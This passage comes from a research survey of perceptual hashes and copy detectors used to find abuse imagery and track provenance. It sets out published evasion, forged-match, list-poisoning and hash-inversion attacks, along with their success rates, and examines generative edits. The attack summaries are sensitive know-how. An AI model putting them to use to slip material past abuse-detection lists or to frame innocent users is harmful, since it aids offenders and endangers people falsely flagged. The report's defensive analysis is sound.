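Hao and colleagues' figures support this only in part. Pictures altered to evade pHash also evaded four other hashes in 32% to 66% of searches, and in 64% to 90% after the researchers adapted the attack for transfer. But the basic attack changed about 31% of the bits in pHash and only 7% to 16% of the bits in the other hashes. Those hashes give similar values to so many unrelated pictures that the researchers had to set strict thresholds, as low as 5% of the bits, which a small change was often enough to cross. A hash that separates unrelated pictures better can use a looser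 threshold, which is harder to cross by accident.

The October 2026 benchmark found much less transfer. Kazempourradi and colleagues altered pictures to evade DINOv2, SSCD and CLIP together, then tested them on the other methods. The pictures evaded every version of DINOv2, including a larger one that the attack had not used. Only 10% evaded the contest winner, which is also a neural network, and none evaded PDQ or a 256-bit version of pHash. A likely reason is that noise aimed at a neural network is mostly fine texture, which PDQ averages away before computing the hash.

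About half of the pictures also evaded one hash that the attack was not aimed at, the ISCC Image-Code, which is part of an international standard for identifying content. The researchers attribute this to faint noise in a white background, which can disrupt the step that trims plain borders. The hash might match photographs with busier backgrounds more reliably.

PDQ resists attacks designed for other systems, but this protects a service only if attackers don't target PDQ itself. In the same benchmark, attacks aimed directly at PDQ evaded it for nearly every picture.

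### Are the deployed hashes robust after all?

Madden and colleagues disagree with the earlier papers. They argue that an attacker with no limits will always succeed eventually, so a test should limit the damage to the picture and the number of queries, and require a minimum change in the hash. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with at most 5,000 queries each and rejected results that were too noisy. Their main criterion for success was a change in more than 30% of the hash's bits. On this basis they conclude that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are notably robust against black-box evasion.

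Their own results support that conclusion for only some of the hashes. The table shows how often the best of their six attacks succeeded, depending on how much of the hash had to change.

| Hash | More than 10% of bits | More than 20% | More than 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |

There is hardly any dispute that PhotoDNA can be evaded. Madden and colleagues evaded it for 92% of the pictures under their own limits. They report that Prokos and colleagues reached 90% with more queries and about twice the distortion. In their appendix, Madden and colleagues name only PDQ and NeuralHash as robust. Counting the bits that differ may exaggerate changes to a PhotoDNA hash, as it did for resized pictures. But Zhang and colleagues instead added up the differences between the numbers in the hashes, and they still evaded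 PhotoDNA every time.

For PDQ, the attack's success rate depends heavily on how much of the hash has to change. The 1% figure applies to a service that tolerates 76 differing bits. Under Meta's limit of 31 bits, or 12% of the hash, the rate would be between the 64% and 10% in the table. A service could raise its threshold to 76 bits for more protection, but it would get more false matches.

The number of queries matters just as much. Madden and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues changed more than 30% of PDQ's bits in 73% of pictures at the same limit on distortion, but used up to eight million queries per picture, 1,600 times as many. PDQ is open-source software, so an attacker can compute the hashes at home instead of uploading eight million nearly identical photographs to a platform, which would surely notice. In the October 2026 benchmark, one PDQ hash took 31 milliseconds on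 a single processor thread. At that speed, eight million would take about three days.

Madden and colleagues also ran the hashes on their own computers, and they say the slow programs limited how many pictures and queries they could process. Their limit of 5,000 is therefore partly due to their equipment. It is reasonable for a hash that only a company's server can compute, but too low for one the attacker has a copy of.

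How much an attack can degrade an image and still count as successful depends on what the attacker wants. Someone passing off an altered photograph as the original needs it to look clean, while someone sharing abuse images may accept visible noise as long as the content remains recognisable. Struppek and colleagues make this point about more robust hashes in general, arguing that they would force attackers to alter pictures more but that people would most likely still recognise the content.

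The two sides mainly tested NeuralHash against different kinds of attackers. Madden and colleagues' black-box attacks changed more than 30% of the hash bits for 28% of pictures, while Struppek and colleagues, using full knowledge of an earlier version, changed half of the hash bits for every picture. Madden and colleagues attribute part of NeuralHash's robustness to the irregular way its hash bits change, which makes query results hard to interpret. That irregularity gives little protection against an attacker who can directly calculate how each pixel affects the hash.

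### Can a service rely on secrecy?

Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks because companies keep the details of their hashes confidential, but PDQ's details were never confidential. They also pointed out that Apple had updated the NeuralHash software since researchers first extracted it. A year later, Zhang and colleagues extracted the network from recent versions of Apple's operating systems. Struppek and colleagues expect extraction to remain possible wherever scanning happens on the user's device, because the device has to hold the model to run it.

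The black-box tests of PhotoDNA all came before Deryck and colleagues described its mathematics, so they may understate what an informed attacker can do.

Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows it, and argue that anyone can estimate it because distances between unrelated pictures are similar from one collection to another. An attacker who is unsure can also change more bits than necessary, though this reduces image quality somewhat. Keeping the hash list secret does not stop someone who has the listed picture and can compare the altered version with it directly.

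Madden and colleagues raise another difficulty for the attacker. An altered picture might stop matching its own entry on the list but match a different one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with lists of 1,000 to 50,000 pictures, and very few of the altered pictures matched another entry. Such matches became more likely as the list grew, so a list of millions would catch more altered pictures.

Adding a secret key to a public network did not help prevent evasion in the October 2026 benchmark. Images altered to evade ordinary DINOv2 also evaded the 256-bit variant, which applies a secret random matrix to DINOv2's output. The attack changes that output, and the matrix does not undo the change.

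Keeping the fingerprinting method secret gives some protection, since the attack on three neural networks failed completely against PDQ. But Hao and colleagues succeeded on TinEye and Bing without knowing how either worked. With secrecy, evasion takes more work and is less certain to succeed, but a service cannot tell how much protection secrecy provides. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that fingerprints are not a security boundary. They also describe their attacks as simple, so a more determined attacker could do at least as well.

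### Calculated noise and generative edits

None of these success rates applies directly to pictures altered with an image generator. Each attack added noise calculated to change an image's hash while leaving the people, objects and background as they were. Someone who uses a generator to replace a background or restyle a photograph usually isn't trying to change the hash. The result may differ from the original in most of its pixels, but many of those differences will cancel out in the hash, as random noise does.

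A generative edit can still push an image past the matching threshold simply by changing a lot of it. A new background may rearrange the large light and dark areas that determine a PDQ hash, while a new texture on a jacket may leave them almost untouched. PDQ may therefore fail to recognise a photograph with a new background, even though it resists noise aimed at other systems. The 100% success rates against neural fingerprints likewise do not show that those fingerprints fail after every generative edit.

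## Can an unrelated image be made to match?

Researchers have forged matches between unrelated images for PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, but PDQ required either a loose matching threshold or visible damage to the picture. Unlike evasion, which lets a listed image through, a forged match makes the system report a picture that does not belong on the list, so the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

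### Accidents and forgeries

In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020), Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer measured how often unaltered ImageNet pictures share a hash by chance. With the 64-bit version of average hashing, 3.9% of pictures had exactly the same hash as another picture. For most other hashes, the rate was below 0.1%. A system that tolerates a few differing bits would produce more of these accidental matches.

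Forging a match with a particular image is harder than evading one. In the worked example, the unrelated image's hash differs from the original's in 8 of 16 bits, and the threshold is 3. Changing any four bits of the original's hash is enough to evade a match. Forging one requires flipping at least five of the eight differing bits, and flipping any of the eight matching bits moves the hashes further apart. The gap is wider with PDQ. At Meta's recommended limit, changing any 32 bits is enough for evasion. An unrelated image starts about 128 bits away, so nearly 100 of those bits have to flip to forge a match.

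With an ideal 256-bit cryptographic hash, matching a chosen code would take about $2^{256}$ attempts, because a failed attempt doesn't show what to try next. But a forger working against a perceptual hash can see whether a small change has brought the code closer to the target, and adjust the image accordingly.

### Who a forged match harms

The simplest forgery alters a harmless picture so that it matches a hash already on the list. Anyone who receives the picture and passes it on then appears to be sharing abuse material. Prokos and colleagues note that services often ban people they have reported, even when the police decide the report was mistaken.

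A forger can also alter a picture before it goes onto the list, so that its hash matches that of a harmless picture the forger has chosen. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer call this poisoning. The report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also lists it as a weakness of perceptual hashes. After poisoning, the system flags unaltered copies of the harmless picture. If that picture comes from a political campaign, the false matches can suppress it, and anyone who sees the alerts can learn who is sharing it.

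Struppek and colleagues worry most about governments and other powerful organisations, which could use forged matches to find their critics or people who support LGBTQ+ rights. They also warn that someone could spread forged pictures widely enough to overwhelm a service's reviewers with false alarms. In provenance services, a forged match can attach a genuine photograph's history to a fake, misleading anyone who trusts the record.

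### Forged matches from 2020 to 2024

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, who worked at Facebook, knew every detail of the hashes they attacked and counted an attempt as successful only if the hashes were identical. They tried nine 256-bit hashes, three simple and six based on neural networks. Between 94% and 100% of their attempts succeeded, and success was slightly more common when the two pictures had similar subjects. Structural similarity between the original and altered images averaged only 0.61 to 0.76 out of 1 for the hashes where they report it, though the paper calls the changes minuscule.

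Struppek and colleagues produced cleaner forgeries against NeuralHash, also with full knowledge of the system. They used 20,580 dog photographs in place of an abuse list and altered 10,000 ImageNet pictures to match them. About 91% of the altered pictures had the same hash as one of the dog photographs. Their structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.96. Some had conspicuous patches of colour, but in most the changes were hard to notice.

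Prokos and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ without using knowledge of their internal workings. They tried to make one image match the other in each of 30 pairs from ImageNet, and succeeded with all 30 for PDQ. For PhotoDNA, they report 17 successes out of 30 in the paper's text, but success rates of 83% to 90% in its tables for different versions of the attack.

These results depend on loose thresholds. The team counted two PDQ hashes as matching if they differed in fewer than 90 bits, about three times Meta's limit. An unrelated picture that starts 128 bits away needs about 40 particular bits to flip to meet that threshold, but nearly 100 to meet Meta's. The researchers could give every PDQ picture a hash identical to its target's, but only by adding heavy visible noise. Closer matches degraded pictures less with PhotoDNA. In one example, the picture remained fairly clear at less than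 a fifth of the distance the team accepted as a match.

Madden and colleagues reached the opposite result with a stricter test, in which none of their forgeries succeeded against PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash. They required the forged hash to differ from its target in less than 10% of its bits, and kept the limits from their evasion tests, including 5,000 queries per picture. They report that Prokos and colleagues had used 600,000 queries for PDQ and two million for PhotoDNA.

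The 10% limit is close to how a service would set PDQ, so the failure at that limit is useful evidence about forgeries that must look clean. The query limit is less realistic, because anyone can run PDQ on their own computer. The test also left out attackers who know the system's internals, and such attackers had already forged exact NeuralHash matches for most pictures.

### Why the best copy detectors are the easiest to forge

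Kazempourradi and colleagues compared methods directly in their October 2026 benchmark. For each test, they altered 100 unrelated product photographs and gave the attacker full knowledge of the method. A forgery counted only if the chosen target came first in the search and passed the threshold. The threshold allowed one false match in a million comparisons. Their detection rates used a stricter threshold of one in ten million, at which forging would be somewhat harder.

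| Method | Altered copies detected | Forged matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest winner | 75.5% | 100% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 97% |
| DINOv2 (smaller) | 61.2% | 36% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 6%, with twice the change |
| CLIP | 35.6% | 5% |

Matches were by far the easiest to forge against the two copy detectors, which had performed best on ordinary edits. Even with half the change allowed in the table, forgeries succeeded for 87% of pictures against the contest winner and 60% against SSCD. Against PDQ and the ISCC Image-Code, they succeeded for only 6% and 4%, even when the changes were large enough to degrade the pictures badly. With only 100 pictures per test, the differences between 4%, 5% and 6% could be due to chance.

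Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to smoothness. Training a copy detector to tolerate edits makes its fingerprint change only gradually as the picture changes. A forger can therefore calculate, at every point, which small change to the picture moves the fingerprint towards the target, and the calculation stays accurate for long enough to get there. PDQ doesn't respond gradually, because its codes change only in whole bits.

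Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP is also a neural network and resisted forgery about as well as PDQ did. CLIP's strict threshold is probably part of the reason. CLIP's fingerprints reflect an image's subject, so many unrelated products have similar fingerprints, and the threshold has to be very strict to keep them apart. It rejects nearly two-thirds of genuine altered copies, and a forgery has to meet the same threshold.

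Although PDQ resists forgery, evasion succeeded for nearly every picture with half as much change. A service that uses PDQ is therefore at greater risk from missed copies than from forged matches. The older results are the best available for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, which the benchmark left out.

### Apple's plan and its safeguards

A service can check a match before acting on it. Apple's plan to scan iCloud uploads, announced in August 2021, included several such checks. Apple developed the plan with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A user's device would compare each photo's NeuralHash with an encrypted list from NCMEC and other child-protection organisations.

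Apple chose to make the comparison with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. The user would not learn what was on the list or whether a photo had matched. Apple would see nothing until enough of one person's photos had matched, and would then receive low-resolution copies of those photos for an employee to examine.

Requiring several matches works very well against accidental ones. Suppose a billion people each have 10,000 photos, and an innocent photo has a one in a million chance of matching anything on the list. About ten million people would have at least one false match. If the service flagged people only after five matches, and photos matched independently, the expected number of innocent people flagged would be less than one. Real photos are less independent. Someone may take ten nearly identical pictures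 of the same scene, and if one matches, the others probably will too.

The same requirement protects much less against forgery, because a forger can make more than one picture. Struppek and colleagues describe a set of manipulated pictures circulating on social media that could get people flagged even if they download only some of them.

Human review deals with forgeries more directly. A reviewer who opens the picture and sees a kayak will dismiss the match, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends review for this reason. On an ordinary platform, review reduces the user's privacy only a little because the company already holds the picture. Prokos and colleagues argue that this changes with end-to-end encryption, which exists to keep the company from seeing the picture. There, a forged match harms the user's privacy as soon as it exposes a private picture to a reviewer, even if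 the reviewer dismisses the match. The reviewers may also be a risk. In 2019 the US Department of Justice charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia, and Prokos and colleagues see moderation staff as an ideal target for such infiltration.

Adding a second, different kind of hash would make forgery harder without exposing anything to a reviewer. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that pictures forged against a simple hash very rarely matched under a neural one, and vice versa, so they recommend using one of each. Two hashes of the same family offer less protection, because forgeries made for one hash often matched under another that shared its early processing steps. They did not test forgeries aimed at both hashes at once.

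Requiring a picture to match under a second hash also reduces detection, because the pair can't find more copies than the weaker hash finds alone. If PDQ were one of the two, the pair would find fewer than half of the altered copies in the October 2026 benchmark. Keeping the second hash secret would help against forgers, but it would then have to run on the company's servers, which would need access to the pictures.

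Within weeks of Apple's announcement, anonymous researchers showed that they could forge NeuralHash matches. But according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024), the plan's critics mainly feared that Apple or NCMEC, if hacked or pressured by a government, could add any hash to a list that nobody outside could inspect. This would require no forgery, because copies of a protest photograph would match if its hash were on the list. Requiring several matches or adding a second hash would not prevent this, and human review would help only if the reviewers were free to reject matches.

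In August 2023, Apple said it had dropped the plan because it could not have built the system without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Researchers have since proposed ways for the public to verify what such a list contains without seeing the images. These would address the critics' main fear but not the problem of forged matches.

### Can someone reconstruct an image from its hash?

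A hash can reveal part of the picture it was made from, so hash lists are less safe to share than they seem. In the worked example, the original's hash, written out in four rows, is a tiny black-and-white picture with light areas at the top left and bottom right. A generative model that has learned what a certain kind of picture usually looks like can fill in the rest. The result will be plausible, but much of the detail comes from the model's training rather than the hash.

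Hawkes and colleagues tested this on average hashing, PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. Using low-budget hardware, they trained a model on 1,000 celebrity portraits and their hashes, then gave it the hashes of other portraits. The reconstructions showed hair colour and length, face shape and some of the background. The researchers judged the reconstructions from PhotoDNA, which has the longest hash, the best. They conclude that organisations should treat hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves.

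Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. They scored each reconstruction by the share of its hash bits that agreed with the original's. They treat 50% agreement as half of the image's features recovered, although two unrelated images also agree on about half of their bits. Images rebuilt from PDQ hashes agreed with their originals on only 54.8% of bits on average. Even the closest differed from its original in about 78 bits, so none would have counted as a match at Meta's limit.

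PhotoDNA's reconstructions scored higher, at 61% under PDQ and 87% under average hashing. But different portraits resemble each other, with a face in the middle and a background around it, which raises the scores. The study did not test whether anyone could recognise the people in the reconstructions.

Madden and colleagues used a different model to reconstruct images from their hashes. It failed on varied photographs for all three deployed hashes, even after they simplified the photographs to black and white. It partly worked on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes. They think the model did better on these images because they share a regular layout, and they report that nobody could recognise the original faces from the rebuilt ones.

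Kazempourradi and colleagues tested inversion more clearly in their October 2026 benchmark. They trained a model on the fingerprints of 100,000 product photographs, then used it to generate a thumbnail of each of 5,000 other photographs from its fingerprint alone. They searched with each thumbnail and checked whether the original ranked first. It did for 1.9% of thumbnails made from CLIP fingerprints, 1.7% with DINOv2, 0.9% with SSCD and 0.2% with PDQ. Guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time, so even the PDQ rate was about ten times better than chance.

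The search test measures whether a thumbnail can single out one picture among thousands. A thumbnail that fails can still reveal something about the picture, and those from the neural fingerprints usually showed the colours, the layout and the type of object. Struppek and colleagues had already found a similar leak in NeuralHash. From the hash alone, a simple classifier picked the right one of 85 categories for 8.8% of pictures, compared with 1.2% by guessing. They argue that this matters little for one hash, but that someone with the hashes of many photos from a device could learn the general content of that device.

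### What this means for sharing hash lists

None of these tests used intimate or abusive images, so they do not show how much a real hash list would reveal about the people pictured. A hash would most likely reveal the general composition of a picture, and perhaps a vague impression of a person. That is far less than the image itself, but it still makes "cannot be reversed" a poor description of a hash.

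There are stronger reasons to keep lists private. The attack by Prokos and colleagues needed only the target's hash, not the picture itself, so a leaked list would give forgers targets. It would also let offenders check in advance whether a particular picture is on it. NCMEC and similar organisations already restrict access by contract. Kazempourradi and colleagues similarly advise provenance services, which may write a picture's fingerprint into a public record, to keep raw fingerprints on the server and publish only versions protected by a secret key, or identifiers that reveal nothing.

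The question is most personal for users of Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people whose sexual images date from before they turned 18. Like StopNCII, it receives only a PDQ hash of each picture, which participating platforms use to look for matches. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes. Its website told users that nobody could recreate their images from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 to say this was wrong, and had received no reply when they published.

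They propose using private set intersection here too, so that platforms would learn only the hashes of pictures they already store. They know of no existing protocol that suits the task, which requires comparing a few hashes from one user with billions from a platform through a third party.

Until one exists, they suggest that people report an image only if it is already online or there is serious reason to think it soon will be. This would still cover most people facing blackmail. Someone who wants to report a picture purely as a precaution would lose real protection in order to avoid a leak that the experiments found to be small for PDQ.

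## What does a generative model change in an image?

A generative model draws new pixels, whereas compression, cropping and calculated noise alter the pixels of an existing picture. The result may look the same as the original or be a new scene in which only a face is familiar. The table orders the main kinds of change by how much of the original usually remains. The order is approximate because a heavy change of a kind listed early can remove more than a light change of a kind listed later.

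| Transformation | What usually remains | What the model draws anew |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration of a near-copy | Subject, layout, colours and most visible detail | Every pixel, with slightly different fine texture |
| Repainting one region | Everything outside the region | Everything inside it |
| Edit by written instruction | Most of what the instruction leaves out | The requested change, often with small unrequested ones |
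| Change of style or viewpoint | The subject and, if only the style changes, the layout | Colour and texture, or the position of everything in the frame |
| Video made from a still | The opening frames, which stay close to the still | Later frames, as people, objects or the camera move |
| New image with a person's likeness | The face | Pose, clothes, setting and light |

### How diffusion editing works

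Many image generators are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to training pictures and train a neural network to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, while a text description steers each step towards a matching picture. This steering is called guidance. An edit can use the same process but start from an existing picture.

An encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder later turns the grid back into pixels. This round trip changes the picture even if nothing alters the grid in between. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss on 4,096 ImageNet pictures. With the paper's own encoder, structural similarity between the original and the decoded picture averaged 0.896, and the typical error was roughly 7 brightness levels out of 255. With an older encoder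 from Stable Diffusion, the similarity was 0.720 and the error roughly 14 levels.

Next, the software mixes the encoded picture with noise. In the version that Batifol and colleagues use to train their model, the mixture is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the encoded picture, $\varepsilon$ is a grid of random numbers of the same size, and $t$ is the amount of noise, from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ the mixture $z_t$ is the picture itself, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. In between, the picture's weight relative to the noise is $(1-t)/t$. That ratio is 4 at $t=0.2$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and only 0.25 at $t=0.8$.

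Finally, the network removes the noise. Batifol and colleagues train theirs to estimate the difference $v=\varepsilon-x$. If the estimate were perfect, subtracting $t\,v$ from the mixture would give back exactly $x$. If the estimate is off by $e$, the recovered picture is off by $t\,e$, so the same error in the estimate changes the picture four times as much at $t=0.8$ as at $t=0.2$. The errors also get bigger as noise increases, because a wider variety of pictures, each combined with suitable noise, could have produced the same mixture. The network produces one that fits its training and the text. Real systems remove the noise in many small steps, but they still can't recover from the mixture what the noise has obscured.

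Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced this way of editing. They demonstrated it by turning rough brushstrokes into realistic photographs. Their formula has the same structure,

$$x(t)=\alpha(t)\,x(0)+\sigma(t)\,z,$$

where $x(0)$ is the picture, $z$ is the noise, and $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are their weights. In one common version $\alpha^2+\sigma^2=1$, so a larger share for the noise always means a smaller share for the picture. Meng and colleagues found that more noise made the results more realistic and less faithful to the input. At the extreme, the model produces a random realistic picture. They also proved an upper limit on how far the result can move from the input, and that limit rises with the noise. A lightly noised picture therefore has to stay close to its source, while a heavily noised one may or may not.

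### Fine detail goes first

As the noise increases, it hides texture first, then small objects, and the broad layout last. Over a large dark area, the noise mostly cancels out, as random noise does inside a hash, and the area stays dark. A strand of hair may cover only a few values, so noise of the same strength hides it.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a similar order when they tested several editing models in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*. They added faint coarse, medium and fine patterns to pictures, edited each picture with and without the pattern, and compared the results. The medium and fine patterns mostly vanished, while the coarse ones mostly survived. Blurring had much the same effect, but JPEG compression did not. The loss of medium and fine patterns is also why regeneration can remove many invisible watermarks.

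Lu and colleagues measured whether a faint coarse pattern survives an edit. The test is encouraging for PDQ, which uses only coarse light and dark. But they compared two edited versions of the same picture, so any rearrangement common to both largely cancelled out. An edit can preserve the faint pattern and still put a bright window where there was a dark wall.

### Editors that take the source as context

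*FLUX.1 Kontext* describes an editing model that starts from pure noise instead of mixing noise into the source picture. It takes the encoded source as a separate input, called context, which remains available at every step. Batifol and colleagues trained it on millions of examples, each with a source picture, an instruction and the desired result. The starting point, at $t=1$, contains none of the source, but the output can be nearly identical to it because the network can copy from the context. The mixing formula therefore cannot be used to predict how much of the source remains, which depends on the training and the instruction.

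In *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Hill (2026) asked six commercial editing systems to reproduce pictures exactly. Each system tried 100 everyday photographs, 50 portraits and 50 generated images three times each. Hill then used DINOv2 to compare small patches of each output with the original, where a distance of 0 means identical fingerprints. Across systems and picture types, average distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 for the three systems trained for editing, and from 0.26 to 0.37 for the three that began as text-to-image models.

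Hill attributes the gap to training, since each group included models with different architectures. But each group had only three systems, so some other difference could be responsible. Hill also turned down the noise for two systems in the second group because their default would have redrawn the picture entirely. The distances for those two systems partly reflect that choice. The pictures sent to the systems also contained a faint added disturbance that the reference copies lacked, which may have raised all the distances somewhat.

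On average, the three systems trained for editing stayed closer to the original on everyday photographs than on portraits. The other three stayed closer on portraits, so the averages don't support Hill's claim that faces were harder for every system to reproduce.

### What is left for a fingerprint to read

PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2 will probably fail at different points in the order. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook diagram that labels PDQ and PhotoDNA "syntactic" and machine-learning methods "semantic". That division is too simple for generative edits because it groups SSCD, a copy detector, with DINOv2, which responds mainly to subject and scene.

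A regenerated near-copy should be the easiest for all of them to match. Its large light and dark areas stay in place, so most PDQ bits should survive, and the subject that DINOv2 encodes is still there. SSCD's training alterations, listed in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022), include crops, colour changes, added text, emoji, compression and strong blur, but no generative edits. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that the blur made SSCD rely less on fine detail. Generative editing removes fine patterns much as blur does, so training on blur may help here too.

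When a model repaints one region, the effect on PDQ follows from the formula for its wave patterns. If $R$ is the repainted region and $\Delta g$ is the change in brightness of each cell, the number for each pattern changes by

$$\Delta C(u,v)=\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\Delta g(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{128}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{128}.$$

Only cells inside the repainted region contribute to the change in the hash, but every bit depends on every cell, so any bit can flip. The share of the picture that the model repainted therefore doesn't determine the share of bits that flip, which depends on how the new brightness compares with the old.

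Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD partly on something similar to repainting. They moved a rectangle from one picture into another and trained the network to match the composite to both sources. SSCD's score is still a poor guide to how much of the original is left. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, built composites that contained all, half, a quarter or none of another picture. A patch-by-patch comparison gave scores of 0.97, 0.51, 0.27 and 0.02. SSCD's scores for the half and quarter composites were much more scattered.

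An image editor given a written instruction but no marked region may redraw the whole picture. Lu and colleagues note that the background often changes without being asked for, although it still looks similar. These small changes may have little effect on any of the three fingerprints. A large requested change, such as a new background, affects PDQ more than the other two. *MONET* lists background substitution among the changes after which SSCD can still match an image but low-frequency hashes such as pHash fail to, though SSCD also wrongly matched some pictures made from the same template.

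Changing the style can leave the layout intact, and PDQ may still match if the pattern of light and dark areas also stays the same. Changing the viewpoint moves everything in the frame, much as rotation does, and also reveals surfaces the original didn't show. DINOv2 may still recognise the subject, but SSCD should treat the result as a different photograph.

A video made from a still passes through several of these stages in a few seconds. Lu and colleagues began their analysis at the fifth frame because the earlier ones closely resembled the still. In the frames they examined, patterns at every scale had almost disappeared, which they attribute to the layout changing as objects or the camera moved. A hash of the still might therefore match only the opening of the clip.

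When a new image keeps only a person's likeness, PDQ and SSCD have nothing to match, and DINOv2 would respond mainly to a similar pose or setting. Batifol and colleagues measured how well their model preserved a person's features by using a separate network that computes face fingerprints.

Batifol and colleagues collected 1,026 editing tasks, based on real uses, as a test set. About half asked for a local change or a change to text in the image, about a quarter asked for a change to the whole image, and about a quarter used the source only as a reference for a character or style. These shares may not reflect how often people make each kind of request.

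### Between a match and chance

Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, and a match requires 31 or fewer. Suppose an edit leaves some bits alone and gives the rest new random values. Half of the new values will equal the old ones by luck. If the edit randomises a share $r$ of the bits, the expected distance is

$$256 \times r \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 128\,r.$$

This passes 31 when $r$ is about 24%, so a picture can stop matching while about three-quarters of its code still comes from the original.

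If half of the bits become random, the expected distance is 64. Under the coin-toss assumption, that is eight standard deviations below the average for unrelated pictures, so the two codes are almost certainly related. A service with a threshold of 31 would still report no match. A looser threshold could detect some of these copies, since the closest unrelated pictures in *A-Tag* are 80 to 100 bits apart, but it would also produce more false matches.

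At a distance near 128, the hash contains no usable trace of the original, so no sensible threshold would produce a match. In a detection rate, this counts as a missed match, just like a copy that the service accepts missing in order to avoid false alarms.

### When does an altered picture stop being a copy?

Batifol and colleagues show a series of pictures that begins with a cartoonish bird. A generative model made each later picture from the one before. In the second, the bird sits in a bar with a beer, in the third there are two birds, and in the fourth the viewer sees them from behind. No single step clearly turns a copy into a new picture, but the fourth has little in common with the first except the character's design.

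Whether the fourth picture is a copy depends on whether "copy" refers to its history or its appearance. Pizzi and colleagues use history, counting two images as copies if they come from the same flat source image. *EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also concerns history, specifically whether an AI editor made one particular picture from another, not whether AI made it at all. In its example, someone has an editor turn the dog in an artwork into a cat and then claims the result as original work.

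Jiang and colleagues formally define one picture as an edit of another if some known editor, given some instruction, would produce it from the other. Nearly any two pictures could meet this definition, because a powerful editor with a long enough description could ignore the source and draw almost anything. They avoid this problem by assuming that no editor can reproduce a picture from an unrelated source. They checked the assumption on 100 unrelated pairs with one editor and a short description, and the results generally looked little like the target.

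Other definitions rely on appearance. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media come from, defines a fingerprint as properties that identify "the content or near duplicates of it". *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (2022), a study of generators that reproduce their training pictures, counts an image as replicated content if an object in it appears identically in a training picture, apart from minor variations. The definition excludes similarity of style as too subjective. Under this definition, the cat would not count as a copy of the dog, but an unchanged chair beside it would make the image replicated content.

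A hash list can only apply a test of appearance, because a hash contains no record of how a picture was made.

The methods in use were built to answer different questions about two images:

- **Is it the same file?** Cryptographic hashes answer this exactly.
- **Is it the same picture, perhaps altered?** This is the purpose of PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and SSCD.
- **Does it show the same event?** None of these methods was built to tell. Two photographs taken a second apart may match because they look alike, while two taken from opposite sides of a room probably won't. DINOv2 may link them if the scene looks similar, but it may also link scenes that have nothing to do with each other.
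- **Does it show the same person?** This is a task for face recognition, which compares faces and ignores the rest of the picture.

For an unedited photograph, the four answers usually agree closely enough that nobody has to choose between them, but generative editing makes them differ. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection that includes frames from videos of paid actors. The organisers used software to swap the faces in around half of these frames, partly so that face recognition could not easily find the originals, and still counted the results as copies. A face swap changes the person but leaves the picture largely the same, while a new image made from someone's likeness keeps the person but changes the picture.

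PDQ fails at its intended task when it misses a lightly regenerated photograph, but it is working correctly when it misses a new scene that shares only a person's face with a listed image, however harmful the new image is. A fingerprint that matched on the face alone would also flag that person's passport photo and holiday pictures.

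## How often is the original still found after a generative edit?

When only one region of a picture is edited, the best fingerprints nearly always rank the original first, although often with a score too low to count as a match. When a diffusion model redraws the whole picture, the same fingerprints usually fail to find the original. Matchers trained on such edits find it about 85% of the time, at least for one common editing method. These results come from separate studies with different pictures, lists and measures, so the edits explain only part of the drop in performance.

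### Edits to one region

In their October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 edited pictures from 500 of the registered product photographs, changing one region in each. The region was a smooth blob covering 1%, 3%, 10% or 25% of the picture. The researchers pasted in part of another photograph, copied in another part of the same one, shifted the colours, covered the region with a text label, or filled it in from its surroundings. For the filling, they used either an older formula or a neural network.

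Only the neural network's fills are generative edits. They make up about a sixth of the test because the researchers balanced the kinds of edit, and the main results pool all kinds. The network also changes less than a text-guided editor might, since it extends the surrounding background into the gap and can't be instructed to draw something new. The benchmark did not test diffusion editing of whole pictures.

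SSCD ranked the original first among the 98,985 registry pictures for 97.9% of the edited pictures. The smaller DINOv2 model did so for 93.4%, PDQ for 74.6% and the ISCC Image-Code for 50.2%.

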